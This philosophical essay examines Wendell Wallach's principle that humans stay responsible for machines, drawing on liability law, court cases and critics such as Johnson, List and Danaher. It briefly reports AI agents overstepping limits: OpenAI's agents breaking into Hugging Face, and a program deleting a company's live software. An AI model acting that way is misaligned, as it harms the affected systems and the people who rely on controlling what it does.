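The reply that best fits Wallach's texts is that responsibility comes from deploying the machine, however well it drives on average. Under Abbott's rule, a family would get nothing if their child died in a crash that no human driver could have avoided, even though the company could easily spread the cost. If there were 125 million computer-driven cars and 10,000 deaths a year, paying 5 million dollars for each death would cost the companies 50 billion dollars a year, or 400 dollars per car.

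The strength of this reply depends on how the extra 400 dollars affects what people buy. If most people buy the safer car anyway, compensating the families is clearly better. If the higher price keeps many of them in cars that kill twice as often, Abbott has a strong case, and the same kind of argument led Wallach to give up the ethical dial. Abbott may also have overestimated the need for a special rule. Casey (2020), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, disputes the widespread view that robots pose formidable problems for the existing law of negligence and defective design.

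### Can standards and codes enforce the principle?

Wallach prefers what he calls soft governance, which includes industry standards, professional codes and insurance policies. He and Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, proposed "governance coordinating committees" to monitor each field, find gaps in its oversight and bring the interested parties together to fill them. The committees would avoid new regulation wherever possible because, in Wallach's view, a law written for current technology may soon be obsolete.

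Wallach acknowledges that soft governance is harder to enforce, so some areas still need law. He conceded that the committees might strike people as hopelessly naive, and he did not know who would fund them or give them authority. Thierer asked what the penalty would be for a developer who ignored the committees' guidelines, and worried that established companies might take them over.

On their own, such committees are too weak to enforce Wallach's principle. A committee could find that nobody will answer for a new delivery robot and still have no power to keep it off the pavement. Careful companies would probably listen, but other companies need checking more.

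Soft governance works better when backed by liability law, which can be simple. A legislature can make deployers pay for harm without predicting how each machine will fail. Wallach seems to want something like this. He told Carnegie Council that society should penalise wrongdoers without trying to write a rule for everything that could go wrong. Courts can also give voluntary standards some force. MeriTalk reports a proposal that would let developers use an optional safety certificate in a negligence case as evidence that they took enough care. The certificate would be a weak defence under strict liability, which applies however careful the developer was.

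Even strong liability law needs a defendant. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a Harvard proposal that sorts AI systems by risk and whether they have an accountable owner. The proposal borrows its categories from medieval English animal law. New York City's business chatbot, which told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips, is a Pomeranian. It makes mistakes, but the city owns it and has to put them right. A self-driving car is a pit bull, dangerous but owned. A wolf is a high-risk system with no identifiable owner, such as a network of AI agents that earns its own money and creates more agents.

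Suing a wolf would achieve nothing, and Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, warns that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may likewise not work well on agents that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret. For these systems, Wallach's check has to come before deployment and include the power to block it. Such a check is hard law, and his principle requires more hard law than he would like.

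### What courts and legislatures have done

Long before machines could learn, courts were rejecting the excuse that a machine was in control. Quartz's *When your self-driving car crashes* describes a motorist, Packin, who blamed his cruise control for his speed. The judge ruled that a motorist who entrusts a car to an automatic device is still driving it.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, applies similar reasoning to AI. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. AIhub published an argument for this approach: when a program deletes a company's live software, people have already set its permissions, designed its training and authorised its use. But AB 316 does not create strict liability. Defendants can still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, so the maker of Matthias's galloping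 robot pet might win.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive would help the injured child more. Under it, a manufacturer can be liable for a defect in a product, including software, without having been careless. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider the effects of its ability to keep learning after sale. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove that someone's carelessness with AI caused harm. People harmed by careless use of AI rather than by a defective product still depend mostly on national law.

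*Benavides v. Tesla* shows how a court can divide responsibility between a driver and a manufacturer. In 2019 a Tesla driver in Florida who was using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, reached for a dropped phone. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend. In August 2025 a federal jury found the driver 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. It put the victims' losses at 129 million dollars, so Tesla's share was about 43 million. The jury also awarded 200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing the company's total to about 243 million. Tesla said it would appeal.

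The percentages of fault have to add up to 100, so each point the jury assigned to the driver reduced the compensation Tesla owed. But under Rule 2 for computing artefacts, a driver's carelessness would not make Tesla any less answerable for risks it could foresee. The punitive damages were closer to that idea, since the jury did not reduce them for the driver's fault.

It is harder to judge what a machine's makers should have foreseen when it does something they never imagined. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which Farrar says surprised their creators. Surprise alone need not excuse a company. Even if OpenAI's staff didn't expect that particular attack, it may have been the kind of thing they should have guarded against.

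## What do critics say against the principle?

### Are responsibility gaps inevitable?

In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, Deborah Johnson (2014) denied that complicated machines must lead to responsibility gaps. A gap would appear only if people decided to build and accept machines that nobody understands or controls, and also decided to accept that nobody answers for what those machines do. A society can make the first decision without making the second. California more or less did so with AB 316, which stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused a harm autonomously.

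Johnson thought Matthias and Sparrow had pictured technology as developing along a fixed path, with each invention leading to the next until people could no longer understand the machines. Scholars who study how technologies develop find that funders, regulators, manufacturers and the public all push designs in different directions. Johnson's example was a 2012 US Department of Defense report, which suggested that the military would focus less on robots that act alone and more on robots that help people decide. Companies have since released many systems that surprise them, so her hint that people might avoid the first decision now looks optimistic, though the second decision is still open.

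Johnson focused mainly on accountability, which she thought depends on expectations shared by those who must answer and those who may question them. A licensed engineer who signs off on a drawing is legally liable for the design, and the public expects engineers to answer for their work partly because the profession's own codes have encouraged that expectation. Nothing about a learning algorithm prevents people from expecting the same of whoever sells it.

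This is very close to Wallach's view, although Johnson was not replying to him and cites him only as a co-author of a paper on machine ethics. She gives his main practical reason for keeping humans responsible, that it pressures developers to make their devices safe. She also worried that talking about the gap as if it were inevitable would make people comfortable with it. But Wallach calls human responsibility a foundational principle, while Johnson thought people would negotiate responsibility separately for each technology. They might hold manufacturers accountable, expect robots to explain themselves, or accept that no human is responsible. If she is right, Wallach has to persuade people to adopt the principle, not just defend it as if it were already in place.

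An agreed practice can settle who must explain and pay, but not who deserves blame. If a village agrees that its shepherd will answer for storms, the shepherd may apologise and pay for the broken roofs but is not at fault for the weather. Matthias would say that blaming a programmer for what a learning machine does is just as unfair. Unlike the shepherd, a company chose to create the danger, but whether it deserves blame depends on how reckless that choice was. So Johnson's argument supports Wallach on accountability and liability but doesn't show that somebody is always culpable.

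### Could the machine be responsible?

Daniel Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, addresses Wallach and Colin Allen's view that "artificial moral agents", machines that make moral decisions, will inevitably arrive. He thinks this means we must either hold back from deploying such machines (or at least keep people supervising them) or quickly change our moral and legal norms so that someone is responsible for the harm they do. Tigard prefers to change the norms, and he argues that we can hold machines themselves responsible in some ways.

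Wallach was less sure than this suggests that the machines were inevitable. In 2007 he said that if it was unclear whether people could manage artificial moral agents, they might have to reconsider building autonomous systems at all.

Tigard asks how many of the ways people hold one another responsible could work on a machine. When parents scold a toddler for drawing on the wall, they are partly teaching, and they don't first establish that the toddler is a full moral agent. Tigard thinks sanctions might similarly improve the behaviour of a machine that learns. He admits that this is a more limited kind of responsibility than people have, and that sanctions are less likely to work on an AI system that has become more intelligent than us.

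Correcting a machine is useful, but it does nothing for the victim. If a delivery robot knocks over a pedestrian, its engineers can penalise that behaviour in training, but the pedestrian still has a broken hip and a hospital bill. Wallach faced the same difficulty in 2007 when he asked how anyone could punish a machine. He wondered whether switching it off was enough and mentioned suggestions to reduce its supply of energy or information, but none of these measures would pay the pedestrian's bill.

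Christian List has a better argument, because he starts with corporations, which we already blame even though they aren't human beings. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* compares them with AI systems. One of its examples is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found the ferry company sloppy from top to bottom. Yet the law never held anyone responsible to a degree that matched the disaster, because it focused on guilty individuals and did not treat the company itself as responsible. List thinks blaming the company might have closed the gap, and that blaming an AI system could sometimes do the same.

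List recognises that wanting someone to blame isn't enough to make something a responsible agent. Nobody holds a hurricane responsible just because no person caused the damage. He argues that a responsible agent must be able to judge right from wrong and act on that judgement, have the information to do so, and control its choices. A company can meet the first condition through procedures such as an ethics committee. List concedes that existing AI systems might not meet these conditions, but he sees no reason in principle why a machine never could.

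Hakli and Mäkelä disagree in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, arguing that even a machine with knowledge and control would not seem to qualify as a moral agent, and that it is hard to see what holding a robot responsible would mean in practice. The practical doubt seems to me more serious. A penalty can change how a corporation behaves because the corporation has a bank account and employees who can lose their jobs, but a self-driving car has neither.

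List would let an autonomous system make high-stakes decisions only if it or its legal representative can bear responsibility, and he would probably also require assets or insurance. Where a system can't realistically be made a responsible agent, he suggests strict liability for its owners or operators. He also insists that people should not escape punishment because "the algorithm did it". Until machines meet his three conditions, List and Wallach would treat most cases in much the same way.

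Legal personhood, which means holding rights and duties in law, such as owning property, signing contracts and facing lawsuits, is a separate matter because the law can grant it to something that has no moral sense. In 2017 a European Parliament report recommended exploring the status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would have to make good any damage they caused. Wallach warned in 2007 that corporations would promote personhood too early. He thought they would want the courts to deal with the actions that designers couldn't fully predict, so that the companies would no longer be responsible for them.

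Suppose a company registers each of its delivery robots as a legal person with $50,000 of insurance, and one of them causes an injury that costs $1 million. The victim sues the robot, collects $50,000 and has to find the other $950,000 elsewhere, while the company keeps its profits. A legislature could prevent this by requiring enough insurance or by letting the victim sue the company for the rest, but then it is hard to see what purpose the robot's personhood would serve. Wallach's later condition, that we debate whether robots are still machines only once they can bear responsibility, does not fully address the problem, because a robot could be a fully responsible moral agent and still have no money.

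Some evidence also suggests that blaming machines takes blame away from people. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham gave participants short scenarios about driving, medicine and war in which people or machines broke or followed norms. Breaking a norm increased blame about as much for machines as for people, and in the third study, more blame for one meant less for the other. Under the rules for computing artefacts that Wallach borrowed, responsibility doesn't shrink when others share it, but these participants did not treat blame that way. If jurors think similarly, a company could benefit from describing its product as an autonomous agent.

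### The tension with *Moral Machines*

Wallach spent years working on how to build machines that make moral decisions, so it may seem odd that he refuses to assign them responsibility. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021) cites a paper he co-wrote when describing a growing concern that artificial moral agents could be a disaster, partly because nobody can say whom to blame when they cause harm.

There is no contradiction if a machine can make good moral choices without being responsible for them. Anderson and Anderson (2019), in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, want machines to behave ethically but think machines lack the qualities that make people responsible. They welcome this because they want the people who designed and built a machine to be blamed for its unethical behaviour. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that several authors use "artificial moral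 agent" in a weaker sense, borrowed from software engineering, that raises no questions about responsibility or rights.

Wallach seems to use the weaker sense. In a podcast interview, *An ethos for the future with Wendell Wallach* (Byford and Wallach, 2024), he spoke of "functionally ethical" systems, such as a home companion robot that has to deal with the ethical problems that come up in its work. But he also said he worries less about superintelligence than about people overestimating a system's intelligence and therefore trusting it with critical decisions.

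A phrase like "moral machine" could encourage that mistake. A nursing home that buys a robot whose maker calls it a moral agent may well decide that fewer nurses need to watch it. Wallach is plainly aware of the danger, since in Human Layer AI's *AI Has No Conscience. Here's Why That's Dangerous* he rejects AI companies' claims that their systems are ethical, but his own vocabulary makes those claims easier to make.

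### Blaming the nearest human

The researcher Madeleine Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. John Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises how this can happen with automated driving. The users get the blame, although they typically have no say in the system's design, and the companies that control the technology escape it.

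The philosopher David Danks thinks that if we just keep saying that a human must always be accountable, we will turn people into "perpetual scapegoats". In the University of Virginia's *Q&A* in 2026, he gave the example of a radiologist who has to sign off on every diagnosis an AI system makes but has no time to check them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful reading takes ten minutes and the hospital schedules 120 scans in an eight-hour shift. The radiologist can check at most 48 properly, so at least 72 of the signatures mean only that someone will take the blame.

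Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue in *The accountability vacuum*, an AIhub article, that the idea of a crumple zone misses part of the harm. Some workers must keep correcting failures they have no authority to fix. When they flag an error, the company treats their report as training data rather than professional judgement, and the system gets credit for reliability that depends on their expertise.

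Danks's criticism applies more to a careless version of Wallach's principle than to what Wallach wrote. Wallach allows the responsible party to be a corporation, and he observed in 2017 that people usually blame the humans when a team of humans and software fails. Danks also wants the companies that create AI systems to bear some of the liability, perhaps under existing product law, and Wallach would have little reason to object.

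The complaint is a stronger objection to Wallach's proposal for weapons, which requires designated personnel to authorise each attack in real time. An officer with ten seconds to approve a target that a computer picked is in the same position as the radiologist, except that the officer may face a war crimes charge. The requirement protects civilians only if the officer has enough time and information to refuse.

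Some of Danks's remedies could recreate the problem he describes. He points out that a company such as OpenAI could negotiate in its contracts who bears liability. A company with strong bargaining power could then pass the liability to a hospital, which could pass the blame to the radiologist, and the patient would have agreed to none of it. Danks also suggests that AI systems may need some form of legal personhood so that they can hold insurance or property for victims to claim. That would work only if someone made sure the systems held enough to cover the claims.

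Some people who get the blame are not scapegoats. The driver in *Benavides v. Tesla* was reaching for a phone and could have watched the road, so unlike the radiologist, he had a realistic chance to prevent the harm.

### Are some gaps welcome?

Danaher thinks we should welcome some responsibility gaps, though almost everyone else in this debate assumes they are bad. He thinks they can relieve people of tragic choices. In a tragic choice, every option violates some moral obligation, and having good reasons doesn't cancel the obligation. A doctor who can save only one of two patients may choose reasonably and still feel guilty about the other.

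People can cope with a tragic choice by persuading themselves that it isn't tragic, or by making it and living with the guilt. They can also delegate it, but then another person usually has to bear the burden. Danaher's example is the distress of content moderators, who make hard decisions on behalf of everyone else. Delegating to a machine causes less distress because the machine doesn't suffer from making the decision. But we get the full benefit only if we accept that the machine isn't responsible and don't trace the responsibility back to ourselves.

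Danaher limits the claim to tragic choices, and to machines that are reliable and take account of the competing moral considerations. He also warns that people who delegate too much may lose the ability to make moral decisions. He doesn't mention Wallach, but they clearly disagree, since Wallach would want someone to answer for the machine's choice however tragic it was.

One reply is that delegating is itself a choice. Danaher discusses a version of this from Ezio Di Nucci, who thinks people keep all their responsibility when they delegate. If a hospital's managers let a program divide the budget among treatments and something went wrong, Di Nucci would hold them as responsible as if they had divided the money themselves. Danaher answers that the decision to delegate can be blameless even if making the tragic choice would not have been. Two parties, for example, can reasonably send a dispute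 to an arbitrator without being responsible for the ruling. He adds that it is often unfair to blame anyone for the outcome of a tragic choice, even when no machine is involved.

That last point seems right, but it weakens the case for the machine. If the doctor doesn't deserve blame, we should stop blaming the doctor, and we don't need a machine to do that. Danaher hopes machines will help break the habit of blaming people unfairly, and he may be right about the psychology. But people can escape that blame without giving up accountability. A hospital can explain why it chose the program, publish how the program weighs one patient against another, and compensate people it wrongly harms, without anyone treating its managers as villains.

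Danaher thinks we might sometimes prefer an opaque program, because one that spells out its tradeoffs makes the tragedy of a choice harder to ignore. It is hard to see how anyone could then confirm that the program weighs the right considerations, as he also requires. Opacity also helps people hide ordinary carelessness. Danaher mentions the charge that Facebook used the complexity of its algorithms as an excuse when it denied past responsibility for antisemitic advertising. To prevent such abuse, he wants people to ask openly, before they delegate a choice, whether it is really tragic. Wallach also wants a check before deployment, but he would want someone to remain accountable afterwards.

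Wallach agrees that many choices have no fully satisfactory answer. In his interview with Byford, he recommended "trade-off ethics", which means looking at the downsides of each option as well as its benefits. He finds that once people do this, the best option is often not much better than the next. But he thinks a choice isn't ethical unless the person making it has faced its downsides, and Danaher wants to spare people from facing them.

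*Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) offers a reason to side with Wallach when someone's life or liberty is at stake. It argues that respect for human dignity requires a moral agent to own such decisions, and that leaving them to a machine can be unjust even if experts agree that the machine decided correctly. Wallach's claim that only moral agents should decide to kill needed a defence like this, which doesn't depend on who gets the blame. The argument also seems to cover the allocation of ventilators, one of Danaher's own examples.

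It is less persuasive when the decision isn't about a particular person. A prisoner seeking parole can reasonably want a human to review the case and take responsibility for the decision, but a patient whose hospital bought fewer scanners on a program's recommendation may reasonably care more about whether the hospital spent the money well.
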